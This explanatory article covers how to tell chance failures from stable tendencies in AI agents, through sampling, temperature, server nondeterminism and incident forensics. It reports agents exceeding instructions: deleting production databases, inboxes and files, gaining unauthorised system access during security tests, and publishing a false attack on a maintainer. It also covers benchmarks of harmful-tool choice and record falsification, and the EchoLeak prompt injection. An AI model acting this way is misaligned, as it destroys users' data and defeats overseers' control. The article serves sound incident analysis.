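# Telling chance failures from stable tendencies in deployed AI models

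## What a single alarming report can and cannot show

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Companies and private users now connect agents to working databases, inboxes and cloud servers, where they sometimes do serious damage. Telling chance failures from stable tendencies means using such an incident to estimate how likely the same agent is to do the same thing again. This is difficult for two reasons. A language model's output is partly random, so an incident is one draw from a random process. We also have to decide what counts as "the same thing again", since an agent that is safe in one situation may fail nearly every time in another.

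Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports Jer Crane's account of an April 2026 failure at PocketOS, the small software company he founded. Crane said that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to Railway, its cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported that rental businesses that relied on PocketOS temporarily lost access to customer records and bookings.

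Crane would want to know whether Cursor might wipe the PocketOS database again. Another Cursor customer, with different code and a different cloud provider, would want to know whether something similar might happen in their own setup. Anthropic has to consider every product that runs the model. The incident is evidence for all three, but none of them can estimate the probability of another failure from it alone.

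### Models, harnesses and transcripts

The model at the centre of an agent is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. Everything the agent does, including any command to delete something, results from a long series of such draws. Two runs of the same task can diverge early, for example when the agent asks the user a question in one and searches for a password in the other, and they can end very differently.

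The harness is the software around the model that supplies instructions, tools and memory and carries out the model's actions. In the PocketOS incident, Cursor provided the harness, while Railway was an outside service the agent could access. The context is all the input available to the model when it produces its next output, including its instructions, its earlier steps and the results from its tools. A transcript is the full record of a session, consisting of the context, the model's outputs and the tool results.

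Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. It also notes that an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). An agent can therefore do a job properly on Monday and botch it on Tuesday without having changed.

### What a tendency is

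A tendency is a conditional probability:

P(behaviour | model version, harness, class of situations)

The vertical bar means "given". A tendency is stable when this probability is high enough for the behaviour to recur when those situations recur. A chance failure is a behaviour that was unlikely even in the exact situation where it occurred. There is no fixed threshold between the two. If the risk is 2% per session, a failure looks like bad luck to someone who uses the agent once, but someone who runs one session a day should expect a failure about every fifty days.

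Researchers usually call a tendency a propensity and distinguish it from a capability. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) describes a capability as what a model can do and a propensity as what it would do. The researchers gave models a safe tool that returned errors and a harmful tool for the same job, with an explicit warning against the harmful one. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% on their measure of how often a model picks the harmful tool. When they gave that tool an innocent-sounding name but left its function and the warning unchanged, the score rose to 59.3%. Each score measures the model's tendency in one class of situations, so neither is its "real" tendency.

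An average over many situations can hide even more. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut that the rules usually forbade. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. They took it in 4 of 210 runs in the baseline version, where the official route was open, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers blocked that route. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 85% of all the shortcuts taken. The 5.1% therefore depends on the researchers' mix of tasks and conditions. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, took no shortcuts in its 168 runs. That is mildly reassuring about shortcuts of this kind, but none of the tasks involved deleting a customer database.

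The class of situations can be too narrow or too wide. The narrowest class contains a single input, and the probability that this input produces the behaviour is its elicitation probability. The widest contains every session, and the share of sessions with the behaviour is the base rate. Crane asks how often this agent deletes data when it runs into a credential error and has the power to delete. That class falls somewhere between the two extremes.

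The harness appears in the formula because a tendency may belong to the whole product and not to the model inside it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Users noticed that it refused to criticise China's ruling party, but the refusals disappeared when people downloaded the model and ran it on its own, so they came from the system around the model. The reverse happens when a harness that requires confirmation before every deletion hides a model's readiness to delete.

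A tendency need not involve intent. A car can have a tendency to stall in cold weather, for example, though it has no intentions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues likewise use their label for shortcuts to describe a type of action, without attributing a particular cause to it. The agents' own apologies do not show whether they acted with intent either. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had "decided to do it on my own", while a Claude agent that deleted a law professor's files during a page-renumbering job blamed "my own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Both statements came from the same kind of sampling process as the actions they explain, and a model can produce a plausible motive whether or not that motive played any part.

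### Four explanations of an incident

The simplest explanation for an alarming report is that it is false or incomplete, or that the fault lies outside the model. A user may forget to mention an instruction that permitted the action, or a tool may return wrong information. But an outside fault does not rule out a problem with the model. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had left the tests open to the internet, and the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic revised that view in a later, fuller assessment, concluding that the models had also discounted considerable evidence that they were on the real internet.

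The failure may also have been chance, meaning that the agent would almost never do the same thing again, even in exactly that situation. Good behaviour can be a fluke in the same way. In one of those incidents, an internal research model recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. When researchers at Anthropic restored the transcript at that point and let the model continue many times, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the continuations, though they noted that it might have stopped later. Someone who read only the original transcript would still have thought the model more restrained than it was.

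An alarming report may also reflect a tendency of the model or product that only particular situations trigger. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. An earlier trial on a small dummy inbox had gone well, and more trials there probably would have too. According to her account, retold in ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*, the real inbox was so large that the agent lost her original instruction. The trigger can also be an obscure technical detail. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are folder entries that lead to another place on the disk. Controlled tests show similar patterns. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced an explicit filing rule with an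 internal reporting practice that led to false records. After this change, all seven models falsified more in a scenario about album sales. In the other four scenarios, many combinations of model and scenario did not change, and almost all of those showed no falsification under either rule.

Finally, the tendency may be broad, with the behaviour recurring in many kinds of situation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0% on Sehwag and colleagues' measure, in scenarios that put the model under pressure in four risk areas. GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model's release, reports that it goes beyond the user's intent more often than its predecessor, partly because it treats actions as permitted unless someone has clearly prohibited them. In one session, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines, but the model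 could not find them and ran its destructive cleanup on three others. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reported that users complained of lost files and emptied database tables after the release. This tendency looks broad, since the same permissive reading of instructions could cause trouble in almost any task. But OpenAI also found that the absolute rates were low and that instructions stressing persistence could make the problem worse, so the low average could reflect either a small risk in every session or a large risk in a few.

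### Two models that fail equally often

Suppose two models have the same base rate of failure, 1 in every 1,000 sessions. Model A has a 0.1% risk of failing in every session, whatever the task. Model B always fails in the 0.1% of sessions that share one feature, such as a folder junction, and never fails in the rest.

Rerunning the reported session from the beginning, with the same task, instructions, files and tools, will distinguish the two models. In twenty reruns, Model A has a 98% chance of never failing (0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98), while Model B fails every time. Counting failures in ordinary use will not distinguish them, because in 1,000 random sessions each model fails once on average and has the same 37% chance of not failing at all.

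| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in a session without the feature | 0.1% | 0% |
| Risk in a session with the feature | 0.1% | 100% |
| Average failures in 1,000 random sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Average failures in 20 reruns of the reported session | 0.02 | 20 |

Model A failed by chance. Model B's failure was just as rare, but it came from a stable tendency that will appear whenever the feature is present. The test works only if the rerun includes that feature. Someone who repeated the request in a fresh folder without a junction would see Model B succeed twenty times and might wrongly attribute the failure to chance.

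Real models are likely to fall between these extremes. If a model has a 30% risk of failure in 1 of every 300 sessions and none in the rest, its base rate is also 0.1%. It would fail in about six of the twenty reruns, but so few runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate. A model can also have both defects. If it has a 0.05% risk of failure in every session and always fails in another 0.05% of sessions, about half of its incidents will be chance failures and half will have a trigger, so rerunning one incident reveals little about the cause of the next.

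### What each explanation means for the remedy

If the fault lies outside the model, retraining the model won't fix it, and an engineer has to repair the tool, the permissions or the configuration. If the failure has a specific trigger, like Model B's, developers can search for the trigger, add it to their tests, correct or block that case and warn the users whose sessions contain it. A broad tendency is harder to fix because no single precaution covers all the situations in which it appears, so the developer has to retrain the model, restrict what it may do or withdraw it.

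When a failure is due to chance, developers have no particular feature of the model to remove. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors into consistent and inconsistent parts, and observes that drawing another sample can often fix inconsistent failures. That helps when someone can compare several answers before using one, but it does not restore a deleted database. The harness and the services around it have to protect against irreversible actions, through confirmation steps, narrow permissions and backups that the agent cannot reach. The total risk may also be large, since at Model A's failure rate, a product that runs a million sessions a day fails about a thousand times a day. PocketOS lost its database and its backups in the same call, and that weakness needed fixing whatever the explanation for the agent's behaviour.

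## Establishing what happened and ruling out causes outside the model

Most tests of whether a failure will recur begin by repeating the session where it happened. An investigator therefore has to save that session first, then find out whether a person, an instruction or a fault in the surrounding software caused the failure. Otherwise the reruns can mislead. For example, if a company repairs a server between the failure and the first rerun, twenty harmless reruns may show only that the repair worked.

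### What to save before the first rerun

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the information investigators need to find an incident's cause, including prompts, tool errors and random seeds. The checklist below builds on theirs and adds the serving route, the hardware and software a request passes through to reach a running copy of the model.

| Item to save | What an investigator cannot do without it |
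|---|---|
| Full transcript, with the model's reasoning if available | Check whether the user permitted the action, or restore the session just before the failure |
| System prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) | Tell behaviour that someone asked for from behaviour that nobody asked for |
| Exact model version | Confirm that a rerun tests the same model |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Reproduce the original probabilities, since a lower temperature can make a rare output rarer still |
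| Tool outputs | Tell a bad decision from a sensible decision based on false information |
| Memory files | Recreate what the agent carried over from earlier sessions |
| Harness version and settings | Find out whether the software dropped or altered part of the context |
| Time of each step | Match the failure to updates, outages and messages from a person |
| Serving route | Repeat the request on the same hardware, or deliberately on different hardware |

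Some of this evidence disappears quickly. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. Many agents can rewrite their memory files, so these files can change within minutes. Asking an agent why it did something also adds text to the session and perhaps to its memory, so the investigator should stop the agent and copy the files before questioning it.

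Ezell and colleagues also recommend recording the state of each tool before, during and after the agent's use of it. A faithful rerun of the PocketOS incident would need a reconstructed copy of the deleted database, the same credential error and the same power to delete.

### What screenshots and outsiders miss

A screenshot usually shows an alarming output and a few lines around it. It omits the system prompt, the memory files, most of the tool results and the earlier messages, in which the user may have asked for that output. It may also be fake. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and became famous for posts in which agents founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts how Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared screenshots. Some led to people's marketing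 accounts, and others showed posts that did not exist on the platform. A security flaw also let people post as any agent.

Even a complete transcript may not include the model's reasoning, which developers often withhold from outsiders. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found in 2025. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Nobody outside Microsoft could tell from the public reports whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The model's reasoning might have helped settle this, although written reasoning does not always match the process that produced a model's actions.

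Outsiders may also not know which model they used, since a developer can change a model without changing its name. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering. A user who had saved an answer with only the name "GPT-4o" could not tell whether it came from before or after the update. OpenAI was unsure what caused the flattery, and suggested that several changes that each looked beneficial had combined badly.

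### Operator instructions and the MJ Rathbun incident

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). He had closed the agent's proposed code change because matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take part in each contribution. The agent then researched his past work and personal information and published the post, which accused him of insecurity and prejudice and included some false details.

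The agent's operator, who had set it up and kept it running, came forward anonymously six days later. Shambaugh quotes the operator's account at length in a later post on The Shamblog. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same harness as the agent that deleted Summer Yue's inbox, with instructions to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The operator said they supervised it very little and often answered its questions with "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. However, one sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is probably missing a "not".

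One important piece of evidence is a file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality and which the agent can edit. Rathbun's version described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole. Nothing in the file called for attacks on people. A Hacker News commenter quoted a passage in which the operator could not say which model had added or changed some of the lines. A saved history of the file could have shown when the combative lines appeared, and perhaps whether a person or the agent wrote them. Shambaugh had asked for that history before the operator came forward.

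He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat. His evidence for autonomy is the speed of the research and writing, the made-up facts, and a prose style very unlike the operator's. The agent had also published a copy of SOUL.md that matched the operator's except for some missing lines at the end, but this is weak corroboration because the operator could post to the agent's blog. The only available logs are of the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where it submitted its code.

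In his forensic post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. This makes it unlikely that a human was doing the work by hand. But it does little to distinguish the 75% case from the 20% case, because the operator could have sent an instruction at any time.

Studies of Moltbook show that it is difficult to infer human involvement from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents normally woke on a schedule, every four hours or more, so Li took regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign of human prompting. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li classed as human-influenced.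 A 44-hour shutdown gave this method some support. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, and irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours.

But software can also be irregular. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of Moltbook's most active agents and classed 99 as irregular, though their median gaps were under four minutes. The most active agent's median gap was 0.012 seconds, far too short for someone typing. The study counted comments as well as posts, so its results do not directly contradict Li's, but they do show that an irregular rhythm cannot establish that a person wrote or requested a particular post.

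Even if Rathbun acted entirely alone, we cannot assign the behaviour to a particular model, because the operator switched between models from several companies and the AI Incident Database lists the model as unknown. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) calls the incident a "real-world warning sign" and describes the agent as autonomous. The warning is reasonable for OpenClaw agents, but the paper is more confident than Shambaugh that the agent was autonomous. News coverage is even less reliable on the details. Ars Technica withdrew an article about the incident because it contained AI-fabricated quotes, as 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*.

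### A changed system prompt

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. One user who asked about a picture of a dog received a long answer about killings of white farmers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). When users objected, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject. We would expect this if the cause was in the system prompt, because an instruction there stays in place when a user objects.

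xAI did blame the system prompt. In a statement quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), the company said that someone had made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI restored the earlier prompt and began publishing its prompts. A week later, The Decoder found that Grok was answering questions about South Africa from mainstream academic sources.

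The pattern of reports rules out chance, because independent failures in separate conversations would not all concern the same political topic on the same day. But a faulty model update could produce the same pattern, so the evidence for a prompt change in particular comes mainly from xAI. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company did not disclose who was responsible or exactly how they had changed the model.

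Judging the model requires knowing the exact wording of its prompt. According to Grok's replies to users, its instructions were to reflect the "white genocide" narrative even in answers to unrelated questions. If that is accurate, the model was following its prompt. If the prompt covered only questions about South Africa, the model was applying it far too widely. Grok's replies cannot establish which of these happened.

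An earlier episode shows that restoring a prompt may not restore the old behaviour. In February 2025 xAI removed instructions that had kept Grok from naming Elon Musk and Donald Trump as sources of misinformation. In tests in April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of them, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests that the company may also have retrained the model or adjusted its output probabilities. Publishing the system prompt helps outside investigators, but it does not let them rule out such changes.

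### Faults in servers and harnesses

In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic traced the problems to three overlapping infrastructure bugs, which InfoQ (2025) describes:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a different context length. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
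- A misconfiguration of servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted the model's output. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2.
- A bug in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chips, disrupted the selection of the most probable next tokens. It affected requests to Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic runs its models on several kinds of hardware, and the symptoms and their frequency varied with the hardware. Two users could therefore send the same request to the same model and get very different results. Anthropic also needed time to work out the extent of the problem. Its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it did not add Opus 3 to its list of affected models until September 12.

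These failures had systematic causes outside the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), although they looked random to users. Suppose each request in the worst hour had an independent 16% chance of hitting the routing error. Someone who repeated a request five times would not have hit the error at all 42% of the time (0.84⁵ ≈ 0.42) and might have blamed the failure on bad luck. An agent that made thirty requests in a session would almost certainly have hit it at least once (1 − 0.84³⁰ ≈ 0.995). After Anthropic fixed the routing, rerunning requests could not have reproduced the original conditions.

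Harnesses can cause similar confusion. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in its coding agent and related products. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. On March 26 it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for more than an hour. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers and, together with other changes, made the code worse. The company reversed or fixed all three by April 20.

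The deleted reasoning is the most relevant to agent failures. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier actions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic reported no resulting destructive actions, but an agent that has lost track of its reasons could plausibly delete something it meant to keep. A user reading the conversation on screen might not know that part of it was missing from the model's context.

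Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems users reported. Two unrelated changes made the deletion bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions even when staff tested the public version. A developer's failure to reproduce a problem is therefore weak evidence against a user's report unless the test uses the same build, settings and kind of session.

### Checks that separate these causes from the model's behaviour

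The easiest check is to place the failure on a timeline of every known change to the model, prompt, harness and servers, and to look for similar reports from other users. A sudden cluster of reports, as with Grok, suggests a shared cause. The absence of a cluster is weaker evidence against one, because Anthropic's overlapping faults produced scattered and inconsistent complaints.

Other checks change one part of the saved session and hold the rest fixed. To test the serving route, the investigator sends the same input to the same model version through another provider or on other hardware. For *Misbehaving Agents & The Impacts of Extreme Instability*, Project VAIL repeatedly asked copies of nominally the same model on different hosts whether they needed to consult an outside reference. Some answers flipped between yes and no even at temperature 0, and they flipped more at the hosts whose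 general behaviour was least stable. The project compared only two groups of hosts and gave no detailed figures, and small numerical differences can cause some flips without any fault. A large difference between routes would still justify looking for a serving problem.

To test the instructions, the investigator compares how the model behaves with the operator's prompt and with the default one. For MJ Rathbun, the investigator would present the same rejected code change to one agent with MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md and another with OpenClaw's standard file. Nobody has identified the model, so the test would have to cover several candidates. If the prompt makes a difference, the investigator can remove its lines one at a time to find which ones matter. Anthropic used this method in 2026 and found that a limit on answer length lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%.

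Testing the harness requires more care, because the test input must match what the harness actually sent. An investigator can bypass the product and send the context directly to the model through the developer's API, which the 2026 Claude Code faults did not affect. But if the investigator replayed one of the faulty sessions with the missing reasoning restored, the model might behave well, and they would learn nothing about the original failure. Investigators can make similar comparisons with memory files and tool outputs, for example by replacing a false tool result with the correct one.

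All these comparisons need repeated runs both with and without the change, because a rare failure can disappear by chance even if the change had no effect. A failure that keeps occurring on a second route, with the default prompt and in another harness, very probably comes from the model.

If changing one part of the setup reliably stops the failure, that part contributed to it. The model may have contributed too, as with Anthropic's misconfigured security tests. Suppose only Rathbun's SOUL.md led to personal attacks. The model would still have a tendency to attack people when someone rejects its work and its prompt contains such instructions. Other operators may write similar prompts, so the model's developer would still have a problem to fix.

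## Why the same model acts differently on the same input

An investigator can rule out faults in the tools and servers, send the model the same input, and still see it do something different. Most of this variation comes from sampling, the random draw that picks each token. The rest comes from small numerical differences in the calculations of the computers that run the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls the first intentional randomness and the second implementation randomness. Sampling is part of the tendency the investigator wants to measure, while the numerical differences mainly make it harder to replay a session exactly.

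### From scores to actions

At each point in a session, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. Dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. Dividing the scores by T widens these gaps when T is below 1 and narrows them when T is above 1.

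Suppose an agent runs into a credential error and can either ask the user for help or delete a storage volume. For simplicity, assume that a single token decides between them and that asking scores 2 points higher than deleting. At temperature T, the probability of deletion is then 1 / (1 + exp(2/T)).

| Temperature | Score gap divided by T | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 0% |
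| 0.5 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 27% |

The formula cannot divide by zero, so at temperature 0 the software picks the token with the highest score. The model's scores are the same in every row of the table, yet the risk at temperature 2 is about fifteen times the risk at 0.5. Any statement of a tendency therefore has to include the sampling settings.

Many services also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities. At temperature 1, asking has a probability of 88%, so a top-p of 0.85 would rule out deletion, while a top-p of 0.95 would leave it at 12%. The cutoff matters most for rare failures, because even a top-p of 0.99 can remove a token with a probability of 0.5%. A rerun without the cutoff might therefore produce a failure that the product could not.

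### How small risks add up over a long task

If each step of a task has an independent probability p of failure, the probability of at least one failure in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 0.1% risk per step gives about a 10% chance of failure over 100 steps and a 63% chance over 1,000. An agent can therefore look safe in short tests and fail often in long jobs, even though the model hasn't changed.

However, the steps are usually not independent, because each one becomes part of the context for the next. An agent that has just found a powerful password is more likely to misuse a password than one that has just asked for help. Many steps, such as reading a file, also carry almost no risk of deletion.

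Dependence between steps can greatly change how many sessions include a failure. Suppose that 1 session in 100 takes a wrong turn at the start, after which every step has a 10% risk of failure, and that the other 99 sessions have no risk. The average risk per step is 0.1%, but only about 1% of 1,000-step sessions will include a failure, compared with 63% if each step had an independent 0.1% risk. An investigator should therefore count the sessions that include a failure rather than calculate that number from an average risk per step.

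### How much agents vary at ordinary settings

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The temperature was 1, the default for most providers. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so they did not cause the differences between runs. The models averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 different tool sequences per task. When two runs differed, the first difference came within the first two steps 60% of the time.

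The agents were more consistent in which tools they used than in what they entered into them, such as search terms and dates. On scales where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the entries. The entries varied more when the request was vague (0.52) than when it was clearly specified (0.72). The agents' final messages almost never matched word for word, even when they used the same tools in the same order.

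A rerun will therefore rarely reproduce an incident exactly, so a grader has to look for the same kind of action. Yagubyan found that runs with inconsistent tool sequences failed more often, while differences in the arguments given to the tools were mostly harmless. Those differences may not be harmless when the action is destructive, since the same deletion tool might erase a test folder in one run and a production database in another with only the argument changed.

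This variation can affect safety. *AI agents don't fail consistently — they fail unpredictably* reports a small test in which the research group Tether Labs had GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, write emails in 19 business scenarios, five times each. Of the 95 emails, 20 contained risky content. The model produced risky content every time in three scenarios. In a fourth, it leaked a password in four runs out of five, and in a fifth, it revealed sensitive information about a competitor only once. Each pass through the 19 scenarios produced about four risky emails, so the totals did not show these differences between scenarios.

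### Why temperature 0 does not measure a tendency

Setting the temperature to 0 hides the probabilities the investigator needs to measure, because the model should then give its most likely answer every time. At that setting, an agent with a 40% probability of deleting and a 60% probability of asking will always ask, while an agent with a 51% probability of deleting will always delete. The first looks perfectly safe and the second looks certain to fail, even though their tendencies are fairly similar.

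A model at temperature 0 may never show the behaviour that is most common at temperature 1. Suppose the agent can begin a deletion with any of three tokens, each with a probability of 20%, and a request for help with only one, which has a probability of 40%. It will delete the volume 60% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured the effect of temperature on coding agents. They ran three models in two harnesses on 500 software-repair tasks, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at each model's recommended temperature, for 60,000 runs in total. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference well within the noise. These results show that no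 standard correction can convert a result at temperature 0 into one at ordinary settings, although they measure task success rather than dangerous behaviour.

Reruns should therefore use the deployed product's settings. These settings vary between products. The AI company Cohere uses a default temperature of 0.3, while AWS's *Request and Response* lists a default of 1 for Anthropic's Claude models. In the deletion example, the risk would be 12% at a temperature of 1 and 0.13% at 0.3. A harness can also override the default without notifying the user.

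Some services now limit outsiders' control over temperature and top-p. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any request that changes either setting from its default. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists similar limits for that model, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, both settings can be changed only when the model's reasoning is turned off. These limits help prevent people from testing at temperature 0 by mistake. The PocketOS incident involved Claude Opus 4.6, which predates Anthropic's change, so anyone rerunning it would have to find out what temperature Cursor had used.

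The amount of reasoning is another setting to match. Claude Opus 4.8 answers without extended reasoning unless the request asks for it, while Claude Opus 5 reasons by default. If an investigator sends the same saved request to both, a difference in behaviour may come from the reasoning rather than another change in the model.

Some services can report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, but these don't remove the need for repeated runs. They cover one token at a time, and an action such as deleting a database may depend on thousands of earlier tokens. They are also not always available. GPT-5.4 provides them only with reasoning turned off.

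### Why temperature 0 can still give different outputs

The same input often gives different outputs even when the software always picks the highest-scoring token, because the scores can change slightly between runs.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's scores depend on a huge number of additions, and a different order can shift them slightly. If two tokens are almost tied for first place, that shift can change which one the model outputs, and every later token then depends on the changed text.

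The same model acts differently on the same input mainly because the number of requests its server handles at once varies. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software groups its additions. Users cannot see or control how busy the server is, so the changes look random. People often attribute these changes to the parallel parts of a chip finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models. When its researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics chip, they got exactly the same result each time.

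*Detent* (2026) identifies several places where this happens. For example, in FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for one part of the calculation, the number of pieces the work is split into depends on the batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics chips can also alter a model's answers at temperature 0, especially in models that reason at length before they answer.

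Mixture-of-experts models have another source of variation because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. *DiFR* (2025) points out that an expert may have limited capacity, so other users' requests in the same batch can affect which experts handle a token. Sending the token to different experts can change the scores more than rounding does.

In September 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab measured how much these effects matter by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and 8 continued with "New York City".

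The model probably rated the two continuations almost equally likely, and these counts show how often conditions on the server changed which one ranked first. They do not mean that the model gives "New York City" a probability of 0.8%. At temperature 1, "New York City" might have appeared in nearly half the answers. Failure counts at temperature 0 have the same problem, because they depend on the server's workload as well as on the model.

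The researchers then replaced the relevant programs with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time to answer 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some improvements.

How much this fix slows a model now depends on how it is engineered. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch of 11 needed identical outputs, the speed of the whole batch fell by 56%. However, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open model, describes a full set of programs that give identical results with little loss of speed, and recommends them for debugging. *Detent* also reports nearly normal speeds.

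For agents, small differences at temperature 0 can lead to very different results. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks in ten supposedly identical runs at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature only made runs diverge later. For DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference moved from token 5 to token 56.

They describe one pair of runs in which an agent had to change a component of Django, a popular web framework. The reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole folder, found the right place and completed the task.

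Repeated runs at temperature 0 may also give less information than their number suggests. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that the remaining variation affected groups of tasks together, probably because those tasks ran under the same server conditions. Twenty reruns sent at the same moment may also share server conditions, which would make them closer to a few independent runs than to twenty.

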